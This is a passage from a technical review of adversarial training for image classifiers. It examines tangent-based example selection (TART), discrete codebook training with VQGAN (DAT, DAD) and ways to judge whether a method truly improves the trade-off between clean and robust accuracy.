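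The normal components are almost equal despite these real differences. The mean tangential component was 0.34, which at 74° implies a total length of about 1.23. For a perturbation of that length, the normal component is 1.22 at the minimum observed tangential component of 0.19 and 1.08 at the maximum of 0.58. The examples that TART keeps therefore point mostly off the manifold, just like those it discards. Its rule roughly halves the total amount of off-manifold training, but nearly all of that reduction comes from leaving half the photographs unattacked.

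These measurements come from a network with standard training. TART computes its perturbations against a classifier that is becoming robust. Such a classifier responds less to directions normal to the manifold, so the angles may be smaller and more varied by the end of training. Yi and colleagues do not report these angles.

### Excessive margins

Another argument for TART concerns the margin, the distance from an image to the decision boundary. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training widens the margin too much along certain directions, which hurts accuracy. Their own remedy, Helper-based Adversarial Training, adds deliberately mislabelled examples to reduce the margin.

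Yi and colleagues borrowed their toy problem. Points in three dimensions belong to one of two classes, which form noisy concentric circles parallel to the $x_1x_2$-plane. The classes also differ in $x_3$, and that coordinate alone is enough to separate them. A small network gave these results:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 56% |
| Ordinary adversarial | 92% | 77% |
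| TART | 96% | 79% |

An attacker can shift a point along $x_3$, so ordinary adversarial training trains the network to ignore that coordinate. The margin in the $x_3$ direction becomes unbounded, and the network must rely on the distance from the centre, which the noise makes unreliable. TART keeps the margin finite, so the network still uses $x_3$ to some extent.

The example shows how an excessive margin can reduce accuracy, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that normal perturbations are just noise. The $x_3$ direction is normal to both circles, yet it perfectly predicts the label, and accuracy falls because training suppresses this fragile feature. TART also leaves half of each batch clean, and the network can relearn $x_3$ from those points regardless of how the algorithm picks them.

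*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) also suggests that excessive margins may explain the loss of clean accuracy, and attributes the excess mainly to examples near the decision boundary. When the limit $\varepsilon$ is large, the perturbed versions of these examples cross the boundary and land among natural images on the other side. On this account, an image's closeness to another class matters, and the angle of its perturbation does not measure that. Helper-based Adversarial Training targets the same fault directly and would have been a useful comparison on CIFAR-10, but Yi and colleagues did not include it.

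### The hemisphere and the reversed rule

The strongest evidence that direction matters comes from artificial data. Yi and colleagues sampled points from a unit hemisphere, divided it evenly into 4, 8 or 16 classes, and mapped it into 100, 200 or 400 dimensions with a linear map that preserves distances. The tangent space at each point is therefore known exactly, without an autoencoder.

They compared TART with its opposite, Reverse-TART. In each epoch both methods used only the points with the largest 25% and the smallest 25% of tangential components. TART attacked the first group and left the second clean, while Reverse-TART did the reverse. TART had higher clean and robust accuracy in all 18 settings, averaged over five runs. A few of them show the range:

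| Dimensions | Classes | Limit $\varepsilon$ | Clean: TART | Clean: reversed | Robust: TART | Robust: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.03 | 95.3% | 91.9% | 63.1% | 57.5% |
| 200 | 8 | 0.05 | 88.0% | 78.1% | 16.5% | 12.7% |
| 400 | 4 | 0.01 | 97.8% | 97.6% | 74.5% | 60.6% |
| 400 | 16 | 0.03 | 82.1% | 70.5% | 4.4% | 4.0% |

Both methods attack the same share of training examples, so the number of clean examples cannot explain the difference. The difference is also impressively consistent, although single comparisons are noisy, with standard deviations of up to almost five points.

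The robust accuracies in the harder settings mean little. If the linear map is a typical random one, then with 400 dimensions and $\varepsilon=0.03$ an attacker can move a point along the hemisphere's surface by nearly half its radius. With 16 classes, that is far enough to move most points into a region with a different true label, so no accurate classifier could be robust in that setting.

A more serious problem is that the two rules attack different points as well as different directions. The classifier's scores change quickly along the surface near the border between two classes but little deep inside a class, so attacks tend to move along the surface more when they start near a border. A large tangential component may therefore only mean that a point is near a border. Attacking such points can help for reasons unrelated to the manifold, as Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) found when they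 selected CIFAR-10 images by their margins in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*.

One could separate the two effects by attacking the same points in both cases, keeping only the tangential part of each perturbation in one and only the normal part in the other, and rescaling them to equal length. The published comparison also has no baseline that chooses points at random, so the difference could arise because TART's rule helps, because Reverse-TART's rule does harm, or both. Yi and colleagues report the reversed rule only for the hemisphere, so it is unknown whether the difference would also appear on photographs, where the tangent spaces are estimates.

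### Would a random half do as well?

On photographs, TART differs from ordinary adversarial training in two ways. It leaves half of each batch clean, and it uses the tangential component to choose which half. Training on clean images tends to raise clean accuracy by itself. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) reports a clean error on CIFAR-10 of 19.4% when every image in a batch is adversarial and 16.6% when half are, with no selection by direction. That 2.8-point gain is larger than TART's 1.94, though the training recipes differ.

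Isolating the effect of the tangent rule would require a control that attacks a random half of each batch, with the same network and settings. Yi and colleagues' appendix on assignment rules tests TART-75 and TART-prop but does not include this control. Its results look much like the effect of simply reducing the total amount of attack. Clean accuracy was 81.53% with every image attacked, 82.14% with 75% attacked and 83.47% with 50%. TART-prop, whose average perturbation limit was probably around 60% of the maximum, reached 83.38%. Halving the latent dimension to 64 kept most of the gain in clean accuracy, which also suggests that the exact tangent space matters little for it.

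The rule might prove useful for robust accuracy, which dilution alone would normally lower. Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024) provide the closest evidence in *On Adversarial Training without Perturbing All Examples*. They attacked a fixed subset of the training images throughout training and never attacked the rest. Robustness spread surprisingly well from the attacked images to the others. A network trained with attacks only on cat pictures had 37.8% robust accuracy on the other nine CIFAR-10 classes.

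Attacking half the images was enough to recover most of the robustness. With an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, and with the hardest images chosen for attack, these were the results on CIFAR-10:

| Images attacked | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 91.9% | 52.1% |
| 15,000 | 90.5% | 63.3% |
| 25,000 | 89.4% | 66.3% |
| All 50,000 | 89.2% | 69.0% |

Attacking a random subset worked about as well as attacking the hardest images, and the pattern was similar for an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. Attacking half the images instead of all of them lowered robust accuracy by 2.7 points and raised clean accuracy by only 0.2 points. If a random half behaved the same way in Yi and colleagues' setting, TART would beat it on both measures, and the advantage would come from the tangent rule.

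But the settings differ in ways that could matter a lot. Losch and colleagues kept the same half throughout, whereas TART's choice changes from batch to batch. Losch and colleagues also used data augmentation and stopped training when robust accuracy peaked, because adversarial training is prone to overfitting. Yi and colleagues trained for 100 epochs without augmentation, so their fully attacked baseline may have overfitted badly. If it did, leaving any half of the images clean could have reduced the overfitting and raised both accuracies.

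Other results point the opposite way. Ye and colleagues attacked a quarter of each batch and added a clean loss on the whole batch:

| Images attacked in each batch | Clean accuracy | PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.73% | 38.02% |
| A random quarter | 71.28% | 30.23% |
| A quarter, favouring small margins | 79.32% | 40.25% |
| A quarter, favouring typical gradients | 73.48% | 32.19% |

Here the choice of images changed clean accuracy by eight points and robust accuracy by ten, so a random half might do much worse than TART. But the result for the random quarter is strange. Attacking fewer images at random should give higher clean accuracy than full adversarial training, as it did for Losch and colleagues, but here clean accuracy was more than seven points lower. Ye and colleagues don't report variation between runs, and a poorly tuned or unlucky run could explain the result.

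The missing control is an algorithm that picks its half of the photographs at random. It can skip the attack on the other half, so with seven PGD steps and one training step, it needs about 4.5 forward and backward passes per photograph instead of 8. It needs no autoencoder or stored tangent spaces, and it works with any augmentation. If it also reached about 83.5% clean accuracy and 36.6% under AutoAttack, there would be no reason to compute the tangent spaces.

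## Training with a learned image codebook on ImageNet

*Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents Discrete Adversarial Training (DAT), which uses a learned image model in adversarial training on the full ImageNet set. DAT raised clean accuracy by 0.1 to 1.6 points for every classifier tested, and usually helped more on unusual images such as sketches. But it gives little protection against strong pixel attacks, and methods without an image model have raised clean accuracy about as much.

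The idea comes from language models, where adversarial training often improves accuracy. Mao, Chen and colleagues suspect this is because text consists of discrete symbols. An attack on text might introduce a typo that a person could also make, so the classifier learns from a realistic example. DAT tries to give images a similar vocabulary of "visual words".

### How VQGAN encodes an image

The vocabulary comes from VQGAN, an image model introduced by Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*. An encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors $v_{ij}$, one for each small region. VQGAN then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook of $K$ learned vectors $e_1,\dots,e_K$:

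$$q(v_{ij})=e_k,\qquad k=\arg\min_{m}\|v_{ij}-e_m\|.$$

A decoder turns the grid of entries back into an image. $Q(x)$ stands for the whole process, from image to reconstruction.

Replacing the encoder's output with the nearest codebook entry either removes a small change or turns it into a jump to a different learned pattern. For example, suppose the codebook contains $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$, and the encoder produces $(0.4,\,0.2)$, whose nearest entry is $(0,0)$. A perturbation that moves the vector to $(0.45,\,0.2)$ leaves the entry unchanged, but one that moves it to $(0.55,\,0.2)$ switches the entry to $(1,0)$.

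The codebook in DAT has 16,384 entries, and each 8 × 8 block of pixels is assigned one code. A 224 × 224 photograph becomes 784 codes of 14 bits each, which take up about 1.4 kilobytes, compared with 150 for the uncompressed pixels.

The output of the nearest-entry step stays constant until the encoder's vector crosses a boundary, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and backpropagation would give the encoder no signal. Esser and colleagues therefore use a straight-through estimator, which copies the gradient unchanged from the chosen entry to the encoder's vector. They train the model to produce reconstructions that are perceptually similar to the originals and that a patch-based discriminator classifies as real. Two further loss terms pull the codebook entries and the encoder's vectors towards each other.

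### The training loop

With VQGAN's weights fixed, DAT repeats four steps:

1. Discretise the photograph to get $\hat{x}=Q(x)$.
2. Compute a perturbation that raises the classifier's loss, $\delta=\alpha\nabla_{\hat{x}}L(f_\theta(\hat{x}),y)$, with $\alpha=0.1$.
3. Add it to the original photograph and discretise again, which gives $x_{\mathrm{adv}}=Q(x+\delta)$.
4. Update the classifier on $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$ with the original label.

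In the second step, DAT takes another shortcut by copying the gradient at $\hat{x}$ to $x$, since the two images are nearly equal. Computing the exact gradient with respect to $x$ would require backpropagating through VQGAN's decoder and encoder, which would more than triple the memory and computation. The attack is therefore a one-step pixel attack followed by a pass through VQGAN, unlike the latent-space attacks that search over the code itself.

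DAT puts no norm limit on $\delta$. At $\alpha=0.1$ the attack changes only 3.8% of the codes, or about 30 of the 784, which should usually leave the object recognisable. Adding a pixel limit didn't improve a ResNet-50's clean accuracy, which was 76.52% without a limit, 76.47% with a limit of 4/255 and 76.10% with 1/255.

*Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes DAT as also training on the original photographs, but the published algorithm uses only the discretised adversarial images. The difference matters when reproducing the method, because training on clean images would by itself help clean accuracy.

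### In what sense the images are on the manifold

Every training image is an output of VQGAN's decoder, so it lies on VQGAN's model of the manifold. This is a fairly weak constraint, because the decoder accepts any grid of codes, including random ones. To generate realistic pictures, Esser and colleagues need a second network, a transformer that learns which codes go together, but DAT doesn't use one. In the comparison with text, the codebook ensures that every word is real, but the words may not form a sensible sentence. DAT's images stay plausible mainly because most of their codes don't change.

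Mao, Chen and colleagues found that DAT's images are closer to real photographs than ordinary pixel attacks are. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a trained network's features on two sets of images, was 14.65 for DAT and 65.18 for pixel attacks. With DAT, clean and attacked batches also had more similar averages and variances inside a ResNet-50. Neither measure tests whether the images still match their labels, and a weaker pixel attack would also have scored closer to the photographs.

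### Accuracy on ImageNet and shifted test sets

Mao, Chen and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a sequence of patches. The larger ViT, ViT-Huge, had first been trained to fill in hidden parts of images.

| Test set | ResNet-50 | With DAT | ViT-B | With DAT | ViT-Huge | With DAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (clean) | 76.13% | 76.52% | 79.91% | 81.46% | 86.90% | 87.02% |
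| V2: newly collected photographs | 63.20% | 65.02% | 67.90% | 70.83% | 78.47% | 78.82% |
| A: photographs chosen to be hard | 0.0% | 4.38% | 19.03% | 30.15% | 68.18% | 68.92% |
| R: art, cartoons and other renditions | 36.17% | 41.90% | 39.46% | 47.34% | 64.12% | 65.61% |
| Sketches | 24.09% | 27.27% | 29.16% | 34.77% | 49.08% | 50.03% |
| Stylised: original textures removed | 7.38% | 10.80% | 16.62% | 23.13% | 26.36% | 32.77% |
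| C: noise, blur, weather (error score) | 76.70 | 74.16 | 54.50 | 44.65 | 33.92 | 31.40 |

Lower is better in the last row. DAT also raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained with two strong augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, from 75.82% to 77.10%.

The gains for ViT-B are substantial. The clean accuracy gains for the plain ResNet-50 and ViT-Huge are so small that repeated training runs are needed to confirm them, since the 50,000-image test set alone gives each ResNet-50 figure a sampling error of about 0.2 points. The ResNet-50's 0.0% on the hard photographs is misleading because that test set was built from photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong, so almost any change to the training would raise the score.

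Reconstruction quality affects clean accuracy on ImageNet, as it did on the smaller data sets. With a VQGAN that used one code per 16 × 16 block, the reconstructions' FID rose from 1.14 to 5.15 and the ResNet-50's clean accuracy fell to 75.65%, below standard training. DALL-E's discretiser, with an FID of 32.01, gave 75.23%. Cutting the codebook from 16,384 entries to 256 left clean accuracy at 76.52%, so codebook size matters less than reconstruction quality.

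### How much the codebook contributes alone

An ablation on ResNet-50 separates the effect of the codebook from that of the attack. One control sets $\alpha=0$, which leaves plain reconstructions, and another replaces 3.8% of the codes at random. In the table, FGSM is the fast gradient sign method, a one-step pixel attack.

| Training images | Clean | Renditions | Sketches | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
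| Photographs | 76.13% | 36.17% | 24.09% | 12.19% |
| Reconstructions, $\alpha=0$ | 76.38% | 38.41% | 24.62% | 23.94% |
| Random code changes | 76.47% | 40.19% | 26.17% | 29.01% |
| DAT, $\alpha=0.1$ | 76.52% | 41.90% | 27.27% | 30.66% |
| DAT, $\alpha=0.2$ | 75.93% | 40.27% | 26.33% | 34.47% |
| DAT, $\alpha=0.4$ | 74.28% | 38.75% | 24.31% | 36.20% |

The codebook alone accounts for 0.25 of the 0.39 points of extra clean accuracy, and random code changes bring this to 0.34. Choosing the codes adversarially adds the other 0.05 points, which is far too small a gain to distinguish from chance. It helps more on renditions and sketches, where it accounts for about a third of the gain. Larger values of $\alpha$ improve resistance to FGSM but lower clean accuracy, which is the usual trade-off.

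Earlier work on vision transformers also found that a codebook can help without any attack. Mao, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness*, fed a ViT the VQGAN code for each patch, either alone or alongside the usual pixel input:

| Input to ViT-B | Clean | Renditions | Sketches | Stylised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 78.73% | 38.15% | 28.60% | 10.39% |
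| Codes | 78.67% | 48.82% | 39.10% | 22.19% |
| Both | 79.48% | 44.77% | 34.59% | 19.38% |

With codes alone, the network beat DAT's ViT-B slightly on renditions and clearly on sketches. Mao, Jiang and colleagues explain that the codes preserve an object's shape but lose local texture, so the network has to rely on how the patches fit together. Their explanation is supported by the effect of removing information about patch positions, which lowered clean accuracy by a relative 2.8% for the pixel network and 29.2% for the network with both inputs. The comparison with DAT isn't exact because, unlike DAT's classifiers, the codes-only network needs the codebook at test time.

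### AdvProp and other methods without an image model

Training on adversarial images can raise clean accuracy on ImageNet even without a manifold constraint. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* with AdvProp, which trains on both clean images and ordinary PGD examples. AdvProp gives clean and adversarial images separate copies of the network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale features using the average and variance of the current batch. At test time, it uses only the clean copy.

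AdvProp raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 0.4 points over standard training, while adversarial training without the separate layers lowered it by 3.2 points. AdvProp also raised the accuracy of a much larger network, EfficientNet-B7, from 84.5% to 85.2%. The separate layers hardly mattered for that network, since mixed training with shared layers reached 85.1%. Xie and colleagues attribute this result to the larger network and a small perturbation limit of 4 on the 0–255 scale.

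In comparisons by Mao, Chen and colleagues, another method had higher clean accuracy than DAT on each architecture. On ResNet-50, AdvProp reached 77.59%, about a point above DAT. On ViT-B, which has no batch normalisation, AdvProp fell slightly below standard training. Pyramid Adversarial Training, a pixel-space method designed for ViTs, reached 81.68% there, against DAT's 81.46%. DAT's advantages are that one recipe works for both architectures and that it often does better on the shifted test sets.

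### Natural shifts and deliberate attacks

A shifted test set is a fixed collection of images, so a classifier can do well on it by learning more about shapes and less about textures. An attacker, however, searches for the change to each image that most harms that particular classifier. Better accuracy on shifted images is therefore weak evidence of better robust accuracy.

DAT helps against weak attacks. It raised accuracy under FGSM from 12.19% to 30.66% for the ResNet-50 and from 44.32% to 51.82% for ViT-B. Mao, Chen and colleagues also report improvements under AutoAttack, but only for perturbation limits up to 1/255, a quarter of the limit Lin and colleagues used on On-Manifold ImageNet.

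DAT looks much less effective in stronger tests. Zhou, Wang and colleagues attacked the same kinds of network and found that DAT raised the ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD from 1.0% to only 5.9%. Under AutoAttack, both the ResNet-50 and ViT-B had 0.0% accuracy with or without DAT. They do not state the size of the attacks, but the result agrees with the earlier finding that training with on-manifold examples alone leaves networks vulnerable to pixel attacks.

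Mao, Chen and colleagues compare DAT with ResNet-50s trained on norm-ball attacks. Training with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255 gave 63.86% clean accuracy, almost 13 points below DAT. This doesn't show that DAT improves the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, because the comparison covers only clean and shifted images and omits the robust accuracy that norm-ball training gains in exchange for lower clean accuracy.

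Also passing the test images through VQGAN raised the DAT ResNet-50's accuracy under FGSM to 55.4% and lowered its clean accuracy to 74.8%. This apparent robustness may partly come from the nearest-entry step blocking the attack's gradient. An attack that uses the straight-through estimator would be a better test.

### Distillation from a vision-language model

Zhou, Wang and colleagues extended DAT with a teacher, CLIP, which learned from a large collection of images and their captions. In discrete adversarial distillation (DAD), they attack the teacher instead of the classifier being trained, discretise the results with VQGAN, and keep only images that the teacher still labels correctly. This gives some protection against changed labels, which DAT lacks. The student $f_\theta$ then learns from the true labels of the photographs and from the teacher's predictions $p_T$:

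$$\min_\theta\; L(f_\theta(x),y)+D\big(f_\theta(x),p_T(x)\big)+D\big(f_\theta(x_{\mathrm{adv}}),p_T(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\big).$$

$D$ is again a distance between predictions. A useful baseline is plain distillation, which drops the last term and so uses no adversarial images:

| Training | ResNet-50, clean | ResNet-50, renditions | ViT-B, clean | ViT-B, renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without distillation | 76.1% | 36.1% | 79.9% | 39.5% |
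| DAT | 76.5% | 42.0% | 81.5% | 47.3% |
| Plain distillation | 77.8% | 47.0% | 78.6% | 51.5% |
| DAD | 75.7% | 51.6% | 79.6% | 65.1% |
| DAT and DAD | 77.8% | 47.7% | 81.9% | 53.2% |

DAD alone slightly lowered clean accuracy but greatly improved accuracy on renditions. Much of that improvement must come from CLIP, which scores 87.7% on renditions. Combining DAT and DAD gave the best clean accuracy for ViT-B, though only 0.4 points above DAT alone. For the ResNet-50, plain distillation, which uses no adversarial images, matched the combination.

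The adversarial search in DAD also involves a trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy on renditions. When Zhou, Wang and colleagues discretised the photographs without attacking them, ViT-B's clean accuracy was 80.9%, 1.3 points higher than with the attack, but its accuracy on renditions was lower, at 49.3%.

DAD's main practical advantage is cost, because the teacher doesn't change and its adversarial images can be reused:

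| Training | Attack steps | Cost relative to standard training |
|---|---|---|
| DAD | 1 | 2× |
| *Fast AdvProp* | 1 | 3× |
| DAT | 1 | 3.5× |
| AdvProp | 5 | 7× |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 10 | 11× |

The figure of 11 comes from ten attack steps and one training step per image, so ordinary adversarial training with fewer attack steps takes less compute. DAT needs only one attack step but has to run VQGAN twice. DAD's figure covers training on the enlarged data set but not the one-off computation for making the images. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) saves time by cutting down the adversarial part of AdvProp. In the tests by Mao, Chen and colleagues, it gave a ResNet-50 76.6% clean accuracy, about the same as DAT, with slightly less compute.

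### Codebooks in 2026

No direct successor to DAT from 2025 or 2026 appears to report both clean accuracy and AutoAttack results at the usual perturbation limits on ImageNet. Researchers still combine codebooks with adversarial training. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026), for example, applies a 128-entry codebook to chest X-rays and trains a small network on top of a fixed encoder, using both clean and perturbed images.

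In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026), Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues attacked UniTok, a discrete image tokenizer that can also classify images by matching them to text. A discrete image tokenizer is an encoder and codebook, like VQGAN's, whose codes (tokens) serve as input to another model. UniTok's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67.3% to 0.0% under AutoAttack with perturbations limited to 2/255. The attack used the straight-through estimator, so the nearest-entry step did not block the gradient.

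They then fine-tuned the encoder so that its vectors for attacked images stayed close to the original encoder's vectors for clean ones. The codebook stayed fixed, and the training needed no labels. The results on ImageNet depend strongly on the perturbation limit in training:

| Training limit | Clean | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 67.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
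| 4/255 | 66.9% | 31.9% | 10.5% |
| 8/255 | 58.3% | 40.3% | 23.6% |
| 12/255 | 50.4% | 36.5% | 25.6% |
| 16/255 | 42.3% | 32.1% | 23.6% |

Training with a perturbation limit of 4/255 made the tokenizer considerably more robust and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. Raising the limit to 8/255 lowered clean accuracy by another 8.6 points. Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest that replacing each vector with the nearest codebook entry may help preserve accuracy, because vectors that stay close enough to the originals get the same codes. Testing this fairly would require applying the same fine-tuning to a continuous encoder.

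They also found that codes are much less stable than Mao, Jiang and colleagues assumed in their work on vision transformers, which describes discrete tokens as invariant under small perturbations. In tests of another tokenizer, TiTok, even attacks that failed to change the predicted label changed about 125 of its 128 tokens. After adversarial fine-tuning, the tokens were stable under the same attacks. A codebook alone therefore doesn't make tokens stable, and the encoder has to learn stability from norm-ball examples.

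## Testing whether the trade-off has been reduced

Higher clean accuracy does not by itself show that a method has reduced the trade-off, because anyone can raise clean accuracy by training on weaker attacks. The method has to reach a pair of clean and robust accuracies that existing methods could not reach with a change of settings. A reader can judge a claim in five steps:

1. Plot clean accuracy against robust accuracy for the new method and for baselines at several settings.
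2. Check whether the new point lies above the line between the baselines on either side of it.
3. Look for controls that separate the effect of the manifold from everything else the method changes.
4. Make sure the robust accuracy comes from AutoAttack or from an attack designed for the method.
5. Repeat the comparison with a standard training recipe, and against the strongest methods of other kinds.

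### Moving along the curve or shifting it

Most adversarial training methods have a setting that controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, such as the perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ or the weight $\beta$ in TRADES. Training with several values of the setting and plotting clean accuracy against robust accuracy gives a curve. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, varied such a setting for two ResNets on CIFAR-10. Raising it lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy in both networks.

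A new method has reduced the trade-off if its point lies above and to the right of the existing curve between clean and robust accuracy. A point on the curve means the method has only traded one kind of accuracy for the other. Comparing the method with a single baseline often isn't enough to distinguish these cases. For instance, DMAT has higher clean accuracy than ordinary adversarial training but slightly lower robust accuracy, which is consistent with either.

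Combining clean and robust accuracy in one score does not help much, because the score can rise without any change of method. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) reports the average of the two accuracies and their harmonic mean, which penalizes imbalance. But in the TRADES experiments of Zhang and colleagues, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 alone lifts the harmonic mean from 41.1% to 62.5%.

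### The interpolation test

On the generated test images of On-Manifold ImageNet, Lin and colleagues measured 73.31% clean accuracy and 38.88% robust accuracy for ordinary adversarial training, and 69.88% and 46.06% for TRADES. DMAT with TRADES has a clean accuracy of 73.17%, between the two. The line between the baselines at that point gives

$$38.88+\frac{73.31-73.17}{73.31-69.88}\times(46.06-38.88)\approx39.2\%.$$

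DMAT with TRADES reaches 42.57%, which is 3.4 points above the line.

The line is a fair minimum because anyone who has both baselines can reach it by choosing between them at random for each image. If they choose TRADES with probability $q$ and ordinary adversarial training otherwise, the expected clean accuracy is the weighted average of the two clean accuracies, which is 73.17% for $q=0.04$.

For robust accuracy, let $A(\delta)$ be 1 if the first classifier still labels an image correctly after the perturbation $\delta$ and 0 if it does not, and let $B(\delta)$ be the same for the second. The attacker knows both classifiers but must choose $\delta$ before the toss, so

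$$\min_\delta\big[(1-q)A(\delta)+qB(\delta)\big]\;\ge\;(1-q)\min_\delta A(\delta)+q\min_\delta B(\delta).$$

The right-hand side lets the attacker use a different perturbation for each classifier, which can only help the attacker. Averaged over the test images, it is exactly the line. The random choice does better than the line whenever no single perturbation fools both classifiers. (It is a yardstick and not a serious defence, since an attacker who could resubmit the same image would eventually get a favourable toss.)

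A method that falls below the line between two baselines has clearly failed to reduce the trade-off, but landing above the line is weaker evidence of success, because the real trade-off curve usually bulges above it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, TRADES with $\beta=1$ beats the line between its results at $\beta=0.1$ and $\beta=5$ by 7.3 points. The baselines therefore need to be close together, as well as good.

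Better baselines do change the verdict on DMAT with TRADES. Lau and colleagues' runs of TRADES and interpolated adversarial training on the same data give higher lines:

| Baselines at the ends of the line | Line at 73.17% clean accuracy | DMAT with TRADES, relative to the line |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training and TRADES, both from Lin | 39.2% | +3.4 points |
| TRADES from Lin, interpolated training from Lau | 42.0% | +0.6 |
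| TRADES and interpolated training, both from Lau | 45.8% | −3.3 |

So DMAT with TRADES has probably not shifted the trade-off curve. Lau and colleagues' joint attack with mixup does much better, scoring 6.3 points above the last of these lines.

The test is inconclusive on the original photographs. Ordinary adversarial training can be one end of the line, but the only baseline with higher clean accuracy than DMAT is the on-manifold network trained with a one-step attack, which has 79.15% clean accuracy and 0.19% accuracy under PGD-50. DMAT is 14 points above that line, but the two ends are so far apart that ordinary adversarial training with a slightly smaller $\varepsilon$ might have done as well. DMAT lost about 0.7 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it gained, whereas Zhang and colleagues' TRADES networks lost 1.1 when $\beta$ fell from 5 to 1. DMAT's smaller loss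 is encouraging, though the data sets and networks are different.

### Controls

On-manifold methods also add training images, weaken the average attack and use more computation. Any of these changes could raise clean accuracy, even if staying on the manifold had no effect.

| Control | What it rules out | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training with a smaller $\varepsilon$, or TRADES with a smaller $\beta$ | The method only weakens the attack | Missing for DMAT and TART |
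| A mix of clean and norm-ball images | Gentler training images are enough | Missing for TART; interpolated training comes close for DMAT |
| Random changes to the latent code | Variety from the generative model is enough | Gave most of the gain on CIFAR-10 for Lau, none on FONTS and EMNIST for Stutz; missing for DMAT |
| Random selection of the images to attack | Attacking fewer images is enough | Missing for TART |
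| Equal computation | Longer training is enough | Missing for DMAT |
| Original test photographs, and baselines trained on photographs | The classifier has only adapted to the generator's output | Lin tested on photographs but trained on reconstructions |

For DMAT, the second control would replace the loss on the on-manifold example with a loss on the unaltered image. If this gave the same clean accuracy, the latent attack would be unnecessary.

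Equal computation matters because DMAT, with its two attacks, needs 12 passes through the classifier for each image, compared with 6 for ordinary adversarial training, even before counting the passes through StyleGAN. A fair baseline would train for twice as many epochs, or on two norm-ball examples per image. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* makes this kind of comparison. Doubling the baseline's training from 400 to 800 epochs raised clean accuracy from 91.12% to 91.43% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 63.35% to 63.96%. The proposed method reached 92.32% and 64.09% in 400 epochs. It therefore keeps most of its gain in clean accuracy when compared with the longer baseline, but its robust accuracy is almost the same.

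A simple control can test whether a method's gains depend on which images it targets. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) softened the labels of training images in proportion to how hard each image is to learn. As a control, they softened every label equally, keeping the average amount the same. On CIFAR-10, targeted softening raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 54.03%, while equal softening raised it only to 51.99%, so most of the gain came from softening the labels of harder images more.

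### Attacks that are strong enough

PGD can badly exaggerate an improvement. Lee and colleagues also tested their method on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, where it raised accuracy under PGD from 52.88% to 76.53%, a gain of almost 24 points. The gain was less than 7 points, from 35.20% to 42.01%, under adaptive auto attack (A³), a stronger test that adapts its starting points.

Much of the evidence for on-manifold training is weaker because it comes from tests without AutoAttack. Lin and colleagues, Ye and colleagues, and Xiao and colleagues in their main comparisons relied on PGD or close relatives of it. Stutz and colleagues published before AutoAttack existed. Lau and colleagues and Yi and colleagues did use AutoAttack, at the usual limit of 8/255, and in Lau's tests DMAT looked much less robust under it than it had under PGD.

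RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. It excludes defences that rely on randomness or on an optimisation loop at test time, because attacks designed for such defences often break them. HyperAI's less selective list, *Adversarial Robustness On Cifar 10*, includes a stochastic network with 92.26% clean accuracy and 82.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, which makes it about ten points more robust than the best deterministic networks discussed below. The AutoAttack result is weak evidence of robustness without a test using an attack that averages over the network's randomness.

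AutoAttack can also fail on an unusual deterministic defence. If a classifier first passes its test images through a generative model or a codebook, the attack has to send gradients through that step too. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack's results suggest that it has overestimated robustness. DMAT and TART don't need to preprocess test images in this way, so AutoAttack suits them well.

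### TASER and the training recipe

A method can pass AutoAttack and still depend on an unusual training recipe. One example is the regulariser in *TASER* (Kozyra and Reinert, 2026), which uses a learned model of the data's density to determine which directions should not affect a classifier's output. It needs neither tangent spaces nor perturbations of its own, and Kozyra and Reinert added it to five kinds of adversarial training.

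Let $p$ be the density of the data. Its score, $s_p=\nabla\log p$, points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. Close to the manifold, that is usually straight back towards it. TASER takes a single output $f$ of the classifier, here a smooth measure of how far the wrong labels are ahead of the right one, and computes

$$\mathcal{L}_pf(x)=\Delta f(x)+s_p(x)^\top\nabla f(x).$$

The first term, the sum of the second derivatives of $f$, measures curvature, and the second measures how quickly $f$ changes along the score. TASER adds the variance of this quantity over each batch to the training loss.

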